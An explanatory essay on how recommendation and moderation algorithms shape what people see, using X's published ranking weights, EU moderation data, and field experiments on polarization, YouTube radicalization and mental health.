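# Recommendation algorithms as regulators of information, and platforms that rank content by human judgment

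## How do algorithms decide what people see, and why call that regulation?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for a user, as in a social media feed or the list of suggested videos next to a YouTube player. Platforms also use content moderation, which means removing, labelling or reducing the reach of content that breaks their rules or the law. Both are now largely automated because people post far more than any staff could review. Together they determine much of many people's information diet, meaning all the information that reaches a person over time.

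For most of its first ten years, Twitter showed posts newest first, from accounts the user followed. Its successor, X, opens on a feed named For You, which mixes those posts with posts from strangers and ranks them all by a computed score. X is convenient to study because the company publishes much of the code. It began doing so in 2023, and on 13 August 2026 it added the working numbers that set the ranking, which its 2025 release had left at zero. However, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) point out in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs.

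### The stages of a feed

Scoring every post on the site for every visitor would take too much computation, so the system first picks a smaller pool of candidates. X (2026) describes two main sources of candidates in the README file for its code. One component, Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. The other, Phoenix, searches everybody else's posts using two neural networks. One network turns the user's profile and recent behaviour into a list of numbers, and the other turns each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Bekavac and Mayer traced an older version of the code and put the pool at about 1,700 posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August release, puts it at a few thousand.

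Simple filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked or muted accounts or contain muted words.

The next step is to predict how the user will respond to each candidate post. Phoenix does this with a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, which X adapted from its Grok language model. The transformer uses the record of what the user liked, replied to and shared to estimate the probability of each action on a list. X's README lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, opening a photo, lingering, following the author, tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The blogger counts about sixty predictions in the August code, some of which are quantities, such as how many seconds the user will spend on the post.

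The system then collapses these predictions into one number. For a user $u$ and a post $p$,

$$\text{score}(u,p)=\sum_a w_a \cdot P(a \mid u,p)$$

where $a$ runs over the possible actions, $P(a \mid u,p)$ is the predicted probability of that action and $w_a$ is a weight that X sets. Actions X wants more of have positive weights. Muting, blocking and reporting have negative ones.

After computing the sum, the system makes a series of adjustments, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the August values. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third about 44%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%, which prevents one account from filling the screen. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. The system can raise one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth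 place. It also spaces out similar posts. It then takes the top 50, runs a final moderation check, and shows 35, using the other 15 to replace any that the check removes. Advertising software may then reorder the posts so that no advertisement appears next to something its buyer would object to.

Other platforms follow much the same outline but differ in the details. In 2016, Google engineers described a similar design for YouTube, in which one neural network narrowed millions of videos to hundreds and a second ranked those by expected viewing time.

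### What the weights decide

Take two posts and some invented numbers. A given user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For post B the chances are 4% and 3%. Let a like count 1 and a reply count 10:

- A scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20
- B scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.34

B goes on top. If a reply has a weight of 2 instead, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.10, so A goes on top. At a weight of 3, both posts score 0.13. The user and the posts are the same in both rankings, and the predictions could be perfect in both. Somebody decided how much a reply is worth relative to a like, and that decision determined which post came first.

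In August, X's actual ratio was 10, as in the first case. Antipov's (2026) Russian report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), gives the fullest list of weights. Hutchinson's (2026) *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* reports the same values for the main positive actions.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
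| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing by other means | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Following an external link | 0.2 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The formula multiplies each weight by a predicted probability and does not count likes or reports that have already happened. Within a day, people had misread the last row, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. Suppose the model gives a certain viewer a 0.01% chance of reporting a post. That lowers the post's score by 0.0001 × 234, or about 0.023, which a 4.7% predicted chance of a like would offset. According to Antipov, X's developers added a note to the code explaining that reports are on average more than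 a thousand times rarer than likes, so a small weight would leave them with no influence.

The numbers in the table partly reflect what X values and partly correct for how rare each action is. That correction may explain why a mute counts for more than a block, which is hard to explain as a view about which is worse. But X still has to choose how much total influence replies should have, because the frequency of replies doesn't settle that. A platform could run experiments and keep whichever weights bring people back on the most days, but it would still have chosen to maximise how often people return.

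X has changed how it weights replies several times. Bekavac and Mayer recount that the 2023 weights set one reply equal to 27 likes, or to 150 if the post's author reacted to it. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to users seeing ragebait, and that the company had known angry replies were bringing people more of it. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes his post. To fix this, X raised the reply weight for posts by friends. Bier called the change a 15x boost, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* interprets the code as adding 15 to the base weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large. Bier's account clearly shows a company using a weight to influence public conversation, though it does not measure what ranking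 by engagement does to people.

X has kept adjusting the weights. Mick, an X user, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code releases, that by early December 2026 the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had moved in four steps from −43.2 to −55.72. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, which discusses the 2023 release, noted that platforms often change such weights and that Twitter had already changed its published table once.

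Some past settings were more obviously political. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code multiplied the score of a post whose author had the paid blue checkmark by 4 for the author's followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 version no longer uses those multipliers. The checkmark is now an input to the ranking model, and outsiders can't directly see how much influence it has.

X states in its README that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. This claim is about inputs, and means that engineers no longer write rules for what makes a post relevant to a given person. People still set the weights, the 75% discount and the bonus for mutual followers, in a configuration file that an employee can edit in an afternoon.

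### Automated moderation

Ranking puts posts in order, and a separate set of rules governs whether a post may appear at all. Platforms enforce these rules mainly with classifiers, models that learn from labelled examples to estimate how likely a post is to be, for example, spam or a threat. The platform picks a threshold and acts on every post that scores above it. It may remove the post, put it behind a warning, or leave it up but stop recommending it, which is usually called demotion.

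Setting the threshold is the same type of choice as setting the weights. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 posts in a million are spam. A loose threshold that catches 95% of the spam and wrongly flags 2% of the other posts would flag 9,500 spam posts and 19,800 legitimate ones, so about two thirds of the flagged posts would be legitimate. A tight threshold that catches 60% of the spam and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other posts would flag only 990 legitimate posts, but it would miss 4,000 spam posts.

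X uses both kinds of threshold. Its code applies one set of rules to posts by authors the viewer follows and a stricter set to posts by strangers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 additional checks in the stricter set. If the loose spam detector flags a post, it disappears from strangers' feeds but stays visible to followers. The author still gets reactions from regular readers and notices only that new readers have stopped coming, which explains at least some complaints of "shadowbanning". Other labels restrict posts further, such as one Antipov mentions for violations of civic integrity rules, which can confine a post to its author's own page.

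The criteria for labeling posts are mostly hidden. Twitter's 2023 release included training code for an abuse classifier, but not the data or the trained weights. Bekavac and Mayer found that filters in the 2025 version rely on Grok, X's language model, to judge whether a post is gore, adult content, spam or violent, and that the code defines none of these terms. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld from the August 2026 release the systems that use Grok to predict rule violations, saying spammers would study them. That is a fair reason, but withholding them means the public can inspect X's ranking formula far more closely than its moderation.

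The best count of automated moderation comes from the European Union. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to give the affected user a "statement of reasons" for each restriction and to file a copy in a public database. Kieran Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* explains that restrictions include demotion and age limits as well as removal. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3,804,771,378 statements from the preceding 180 days, filed by 367 platforms. That is about 21 million decisions a day, and 43% of them were fully automated.

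Kieran Maynard, who maintains a monthly breakdown of the database, warns that a few marketplaces dominate it, with Google Shopping alone delisting hundreds of millions of products in a month. Unsafe products and missing consumer information are two of the three violations that platforms report most often. The total of 3.8 billion is therefore good evidence of the scale at which machines apply rules, but not of how many opinions they censor. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in the law's first two years. One cannot calculate an error rate from this figure without knowing how many people complained.

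### Signals and judgments

The ranking formula uses almost only engagement signals. These are recorded behaviours, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, that the system uses to predict what a user will do next. The alternative is an explicit judgment, a person's deliberate statement about the worth of content, given as a rating, a comparison or a survey answer. Platforms have enormous quantities of engagement signals because people produce them just by using the product, but someone has to ask for explicit judgments.

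The border between behaviour and judgment is a little blurred. A like can mean "this is good", "I saw this" or "happy birthday". Tapping "not interested" is deliberate, but it expresses the reader's own taste, and a person may tap it on an excellent article about tax law. Reporting a post comes closest to a judgment of worth, but the ranking formula treats a report as one more behaviour to predict, using the likelihood that this viewer will report the post. X can also show a survey in the twelfth position of the feed. The important distinction for what follows is between ranking by predicted behaviour and ranking by what people have said is worth seeing.

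### Is this regulation?

The argument for taking the second route starts from the claim, made in *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021), that large recommendation and moderation algorithms are "the de-facto regulators of the information diet of billions of humans". The paper introduced an open platform, also called Tournesol, where volunteers compare YouTube videos to say which should be widely recommended. Most of the paper's authors belonged to the association that runs the platform, so they were describing a problem that their own project was meant to address.

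Hoang and colleagues argue that large societies have long relied on "intermediate bodies", such as lawmakers, journalists, teachers and public health officials, to judge which messages to suppress, pass on or amplify. As life moved online, platforms took over this work, and the older bodies lacked the tools to do it there. For example, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube banned a sitting US president after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 (the paper gives the year as 2020), without waiting for a court. During the COVID-19 pandemic, platforms also had to decide what counted as health misinformation, often months before the World Health Organization or the US Centers for Disease Control did.

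Both are examples of platforms exercising power, but they are weaker examples of algorithms doing so. Executives made the decision about the president, in public and under intense pressure. In the pandemic case, YouTube was largely enforcing somebody else's judgment, since its policy barred claims that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities. A better example is the figure Hoang and colleagues give for YouTube, where recommendations led to 70% of a billion hours of daily viewing. The figure comes from a 2018 source and counts all viewing that began with a recommendation, some of which might have happened anyway. Still, no editor or ministry ever influenced that much of what people watched.

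In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that private design can regulate behavior. He named four constraints on what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which online means code. A speed bump, for example, is architecture that slows drivers without a police officer present. Kate Klonick's article *The New Governors* (2018) described how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter had built systems of rules, trained enforcers and appeals for users' speech, and concluded that the companies were best understood as governing. In *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), Tarleton Gillespie argued that moderation is central to what a platform sells.

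Klonick and Gillespie wrote mainly about what platforms take down. Hoang and colleagues emphasize what platforms promote and the data from which the software learns what to promote. The shift is sound because changing how much replies count in the ranking affects the order of every feed, while a removal rule applies only to the posts that break it.

Ranking also affects the people who write the posts. Within days of the August release, the trade press was turning the weights into advice, as in Hutchinson's article on "key posting strategies". Mick keeps a list of what the algorithm rewards and penalises, including the risk of posting three times in a row. X has begun to label posts that fish for replies and says it does not count predicted replies when ranking them, though Mick could not confirm that the final switch is on. As with a tax code, the rule-maker sets an incentive, people learn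 to game it, and the rule-maker adds a rule against the gaming.

Still, there are good reasons not to call this regulation. Users choose whom to follow, and on X, following an author brings their posts into the pool, exempts their original posts from the 25% reduction and removes those 26 checks. Users can also switch to the Following feed or close their accounts, whereas nobody can opt out of a food safety agency in that way.

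This argument works better for readers than for authors. A reader who leaves X loses some convenience and some contacts, but a journalist or a small business loses an audience, which stays on X under the same ranking weights. Leaving also doesn't change what one's neighbours and fellow voters see. Following somebody lets a user choose sources, but gives no say in whether a reply should count ten times as much as a like. The option to leave therefore limits a platform's power, probably more over entertainment than over news or politics, but doesn't remove it.

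The other objection is that a regulator has coercive power and public duties, and a platform has neither. X cannot fine or imprison anyone. The banned president launched his own network, Truth Social, and got his Twitter account back in 2022 after the company was sold. States can coerce platforms. Bekavac and Mayer note that the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. If "regulator" means a body with legal authority, the objection is correct, and calling platforms "de facto" regulators does not answer it.

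Recommendation algorithms still count as regulators in Lessig's sense, since a speed bump also regulates without legal authority. A public regulator must ordinarily act within a mandate, give reasons and answer to a court. Until recently, a platform that reorders what hundreds of millions of people read had to do none of this, and European law now requires some of it. Hoang and colleagues would probably agree that platforms lack a regulator's obligations, since that is much of their complaint.

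## What harm has been traced to ranking by engagement?

Critics blame engagement ranking for misinformation, political hatred, extremism and depression. Ranking causes these harms only if it changes what people see, and what they see then changes their beliefs, feelings or health. The evidence for the first effect is strong. Most experiments have not detected the second, though two recent ones on X did.

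The most useful studies are field experiments, in which researchers randomly assign real users to different feeds and compare the groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the feed.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest of these experiments ran around the 2020 US presidential election, in a partnership between outside academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) describe giving randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December, while the other volunteers kept the usual ranked feed. Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess teaches, puts the samples at about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users.

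*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, and that some moved to TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Facebook's ranking had apparently been reducing untrustworthy content but increasing uncivil content. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, but posts from the other side also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%.

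After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in their views on issues, knowledge of the election, rate of voting or affective polarization (the dislike that supporters of one party feel for the other).

In one of two companion experiments, researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a group of Facebook users. This cut the share of untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5% but left polarization unchanged. By one analysis, the users also learned less news. In the other experiment, researchers reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes they had named in advance.

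The blogger tecunningham (2023) complained that most commentary on these experiments ignored how small an effect they could have missed, and that "no effect" here should be read as no effect larger than about 0.03 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. A shift of 0.03 would move somebody from the exact middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. The experiments therefore put a tight limit on what three months of a different feed did to the average volunteer, but they don't show what years of the ranked feed had already done.

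### The emergency changes

Readers also did not know at first that, for part of the study, the researchers were comparing a chronological feed with an unusually restrictive version of Facebook's algorithm. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, many of them meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The comparison group was using that ranked feed.

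Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% during the emergency period. They concluded that the changes might explain a considerable part of the difference in untrustworthy content that Guess and colleagues had reported.

In the original study, the ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, or 59.1% as much. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's figure by 24% for the entire experiment, then without them it would have had about 78% as much (59.1 ÷ 0.76), which is still about 22% less than the chronological feed. This probably overstates the correction, because the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on election day, almost six weeks into a thirteen-week study. However, the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge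 of election falsehoods could have hidden part of the true drop. The finding about exposure looks weaker after the critique, but it probably still holds.

The critique is more damaging to general claims about "the algorithm", because the null results on attitudes come from a feed that Meta had temporarily made safer, and nobody outside the company knows exactly when most of the 63 changes began or ended. *Science* published the objection with a reply from the original authors (Beckwith, 2024, *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al*). According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that the researchers had not widely discussed the changes. Meta said it had been forthcoming about them.

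### Turning X's algorithm on

Guess and colleagues turned off the feed algorithm for people who were already using it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also turned it on for people who had not been using it, and found an effect in that group.

In 2023 X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, without X's help, and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and 24% the chronological one. Several hundred also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds.

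| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm favoured conservative posts more than liberal ones, though liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by nearly two to one in this sample. News changed the most, losing more than half its share. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, as one would expect from a system that ranks by engagement.

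About 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed. Those whom the researchers moved to the algorithmic feed ended up with more conservative opinions than those who stayed:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
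- They were 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably.

An index of all the questions on policy and current news shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Party identification and affective polarization did not change.

Turning off the algorithmic feed changed none of these opinions among the roughly 3,800 people who had started on it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm changes whom people follow. By the end, 11.7% of the participants who switched it on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. Users who later return to the chronological feed still follow those accounts. This would also help explain the 2020 results, since Facebook's volunteers had spent years with a ranked feed before the researchers removed it. Leaving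 a platform altogether does cut people off from the accounts they follow, and a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook reduced political polarization.

I̶t is an appealing explanation, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence for the basic effect.

The figures on followed accounts come from only 556 people. Users who had picked the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the rest. The asymmetry held when the team reweighted the two groups to match on such traits, but the groups may still differ in ways nobody measured, such as how much they like to control what they read. The main estimates are also imprecise. The 5.5-point effect has a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 10.2.

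Whether a shift to the right counts as harm depends on one's politics, but the result matters either way because X's design moved these users' opinions in a direction they had not chosen. It is less clear that engagement ranking was responsible, because the experiment tested X's whole algorithm, which in 2023 also boosted posts by paying subscribers. If those subscribers leaned right, some of the tilt came from the boost. However, Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners.

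### Moving hostile posts up and down

Affective polarization did change when researchers targeted hostile posts directly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered X's feed before the user saw it (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Their 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, gives the details.

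A language model scored every political post for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of what participants saw. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of ordinary use and seven of treatment, and 1,256 people completed it. For one group, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91%. For another, it inserted extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group.

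Participants rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts finished 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who saw more finished 2.48 degrees colder. Northeastern University, where one of the authors works, reports a change of about two points in each direction for the published version. The preprint equates a change of this size with roughly three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. That comparison is only about the size of the effect. The final survey came one day after the treatment ended, so it could not measure how long the effect lasts.

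The extension also placed short surveys inside the feed. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness nearly 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. Seeing more of them raised both by similar amounts. These differences were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably brief.

This is the most direct evidence that a ranking decision can make people dislike each other more, but a 91% cut and a 23% increase produced effects of about the same size, when a simple dose-response relationship would make the first about four times as large. The confidence intervals are wide enough to allow for that difference (the warming effect could be anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees), so the similarity may be due to chance. The sample was also narrow. Two thirds of participants were Democrats, all used X on a desktop computer, and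 the team excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political.

The link between engagement ranking and hostile posts is indirect. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A system that rewards engagement would therefore promote hostility mainly by promoting politics in general. However, an audit of Twitter by Milli and others found that its ranking did amplify hostile political posts. Showing users fewer hostile political posts had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, so a platform might be able to do this without losing engagement.

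### Radicalization on YouTube

The best-known accusation is against YouTube. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that it might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Tufekci had noticed that its recommendations seemed to become steadily more extreme, moving from videos of Trump rallies to white supremacist rants, and from jogging to ultramarathons.

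A filter bubble gives people more of what they already agree with, while a rabbit hole gives them increasingly extreme versions of it. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of attempts to find either one on YouTube.

An influential early audit of YouTube, by Manoel Ribeiro and others in 2020, covered 349 channels, more than 330,000 videos and nearly six million commenters. People who commented on mildly radical channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right", meaning white nationalist, channels. The researchers also found that YouTube recommended alt-right channels alongside the milder ones, but never directly alongside mainstream media. This pattern would appear if YouTube led people to extremism, but also if some people were already moving towards the far right and used YouTube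 along the way. Comments are not enough evidence to distinguish the two explanations.

Later researchers tried to separate the algorithm's effect from viewers' own choices, some by studying real users. Homa Hosseinmardi's team tracked web browsing and found that people often arrived at political videos through links on other websites. Annie Chen's team combined a national survey with browser plugins and found that few people watched extremist channels, and that those who did mostly subscribed to them already. The headline of Paul's article, *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, summarizes this sort of result. Viewing was also associated with hostile attitudes towards women. Subscribers didn't need recommendations to keep watching, but their subscriptions don't show how they first found the channels.

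Muhammad Haroon's team trained 100,000 automated accounts to behave like viewers of different political leanings. They concluded that YouTube steered right-wing accounts towards ideologically extreme videos, but the increase in extremity along a chain of recommendations was small. In 2024 Hosseinmardi and others published a study using "counterfactual bots". Each bot first watched the videos in a real person's history, so that YouTube would treat it as that person. It then followed recommendations by a fixed rule, and the researchers compared what it watched with what the real person went on to watch. The difference measures the effect of the person's own choices. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes Ribeiro, who also worked on this study, as saying that somebody who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than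 they normally do. When bots with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, the history soon stopped affecting YouTube's recommendations.

Most of this later work came after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019. It is evidence against a rabbit hole in recent years, but Tufekci could still have been right in 2018.

While all of these studies examine what YouTube shows, Liu and colleagues tested how recommendations affect viewers. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and recruited 8,883 Americans across four experiments. In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then chose from four recommendations, up to four times. Half were offered two videos from each side. The other half were offered three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that did not, a stronger slant than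 YouTube's own.

The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points, compared with the balanced sets. They hardly changed opinions. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1, but only two groups showed a shift. Both were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. In a fourth experiment, the team assigned some people to an artificial rabbit hole of increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage. It had no more effect than a sequence that stayed equally extreme throughout.

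These null results are more informative than many, because the same experiments did detect persuasion. Moderates assigned to start with a conservative video sometimes ended up more conservative than those assigned to start with a liberal one, but tilting the recommendations had little additional effect. However, sessions averaged 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment but very short compared with years of watching YouTube. The recommendations also did not adapt to each person's history.

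Researchers have studied newer formats less. Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, started from 500 short videos on the South China Sea dispute and 500 on general topics, and followed the recommendations from each for ten steps. Recommendations that began with the South China Sea videos moved further from their starting subject than those that began with general videos. They seem to have led away from politics more than further into it, but the researchers used sessions with no login or history and did not measure extremity or any effect on viewers.

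### Mental health

Evidence that social media as a whole slightly worsens mental health is reasonably good. Evidence that ranking is the cause is poor.

The experiments on ranking provide little evidence on this question. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's algorithm on or off had no significant effect on reported life satisfaction. Piccardi and colleagues found the brief changes in anger and sadness described above. Both teams studied adults, and neither set out to measure depression or anxiety.

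Other researchers have paid people to stop using a platform. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott and others, reported that leaving Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections improved people's wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations. The 2020 partnership with Meta repeated the test on a larger scale. Six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by about 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by about 0.04. These average benefits are small, and the studies can't isolate the effect of ranking, because people who deactivate an account also give up messages, photos of friends and advertising.

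A historical study suggests that ranking cannot explain all of the harm from social media. Facebook opened to American colleges in batches from 2004, and *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, compared students at colleges with and without access. It found that Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. The site had no news feed at the time, so it was not ranking posts by engagement. The evidence suggested that the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

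A more specific worry is that ranking by engagement repeatedly shows vulnerable people the same harmful material. If a depressed teenager lingers on videos about self-harm, a system that treats lingering as a reason to show more will plausibly supply them, because it cannot distinguish a symptom from ordinary interest. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, died after seeing large amounts of material about depression, self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. In 2022 a coroner in London concluded that this material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way" and that algorithms had selected some of it without her asking. In the same year the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened TikTok accounts with a stated age of 13 and lingered on videos about body image and mental health. One account received suicide-related content within three minutes.

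Tests of this kind show what users are exposed to, and an inquest can establish what probably happened to one person. Neither can establish how many teenagers become ill because of the videos recommended to them. Nor can the European findings against TikTok or the US jury verdict that followed similar complaints. An experiment that showed self-harm videos to randomly chosen children could answer the question, but it would be unethical. Researchers could instead remove such videos from some feeds, though they would generally need a platform's cooperation.

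### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what each team changed. A chronological feed changes many things. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, and these effects may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one kind of content, among people who saw a lot of it. About a third of what their participants saw was political, while posts linking to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook in 2020. The definitions differ, but Facebook feeds probably had much less of this content to remove.

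Whether a study finds an effect also depends on which outcome it measures. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in people's views on current events but not in their party loyalty, which most Americans settle early and rarely revise. The 2020 studies took place in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when few people were still undecided.

Volunteers also differ from typical users. Only 1.3% of the Facebook users who saw the invitation to the reshares study agreed to take part, and those in its control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user. Researchers can reweight the sample by age, politics or activity, but not by whatever makes people volunteer. A platform may also change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone, as Facebook did.

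These findings can support a good case that the harms are overstated. Researchers have made large changes to the feeds of tens of thousands of people on several platforms, and attitudes have mostly not changed. Guess takes this view of the 2020 results in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. Users' own tastes explain much of what looks like the algorithm's effect. Viewers of extremist channels subscribe to them, and YouTube's recommendations would lead many of these viewers back towards moderate content. Persuasion is difficult in general, and social media is only one of the places where people encounter politics. The most popular remedy, a chronological feed, showed Facebook users more untrustworthy content. Even the effects found on X are modest, and X attracts people who care about politics.

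The reply is that nearly all these experiments treat one person at a time and leave the rest of society as it was. Let $Y_i$ be how coldly person $i$ feels towards the other party. Let $A_i$ be 1 if that person's feed ranks by engagement and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\bar{A}$ be the share of all users whose feeds do. A simple model is

$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta A_i + \gamma \bar{A}$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of a person's own feed, and $\gamma$ is the effect of living among people who have such feeds. An experiment on 20,000 out of 200 million users changes $A_i$ for the participants but leaves $\bar{A}$ almost at 1, so it can only estimate $\beta$. Turning off engagement ranking for everyone would have an effect of $\beta + \gamma$. If $\beta$ were 0.5 degrees and $\gamma$ were 4, a perfectly executed experiment would measure half a degree and miss eight ninths of the total effect.

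There are reasons to think $\gamma$ is above zero. As Iyer notes, participants with a chronological feed still saw posts by friends whose feeds were ranked, and the ranking influenced what those friends shared. What politicians, journalists and video makers produce to suit the ranking also reaches everybody, including the control group and people who have never opened an account. Liu and colleagues concede that their design, like nearly all research on YouTube, takes the supply of videos as given.

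Averages can also hide rare but serious effects. If YouTube's recommendations pushed one viewer in a thousand halfway across the policy scale, the average would move by 0.0005, a fortieth of the smallest shift that Liu and colleagues could reliably detect. Paul cites a count of 247 million Americans who regularly use YouTube, so an effect that rare would still reach 247,000 of them.

The argument about society as a whole is a sound criticism of the experiments, but it does not supply the missing evidence. $\gamma$ could be large, close to zero or negative, and a theory that no feasible experiment could contradict should not be presumed true. The Facebook rollout study compared entire colleges, so it captured the effect of everyone around a student joining too. To gather such evidence about ranking, a platform could similarly change its ranking for whole cities or countries and wait long enough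 for the people who write the posts to adapt.

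## Why do clicks differ from what people judge worth seeing?

A feed that fills people's evening with things they would rather not have watched serves them badly, even if it doesn't make them ill or change their politics. Whether engagement ranking does this depends on how well people's behaviour reflects what they want. Economists often assume that people's choices show what they prefer, an idea they call revealed preference.

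Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, challenge the assumption with an imaginary "smart pantry" that orders food according to what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to cope by buying only a few small bags. The pantry detects that every bag gets eaten and orders more and larger ones. It predicts eating very well, yet the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to. More data would not fix this, because the data are all about eating. The designer also needs a theory of how wants turn into behaviour, much as a submarine commander needs the physics of sound in water to interpret sonar echoes.

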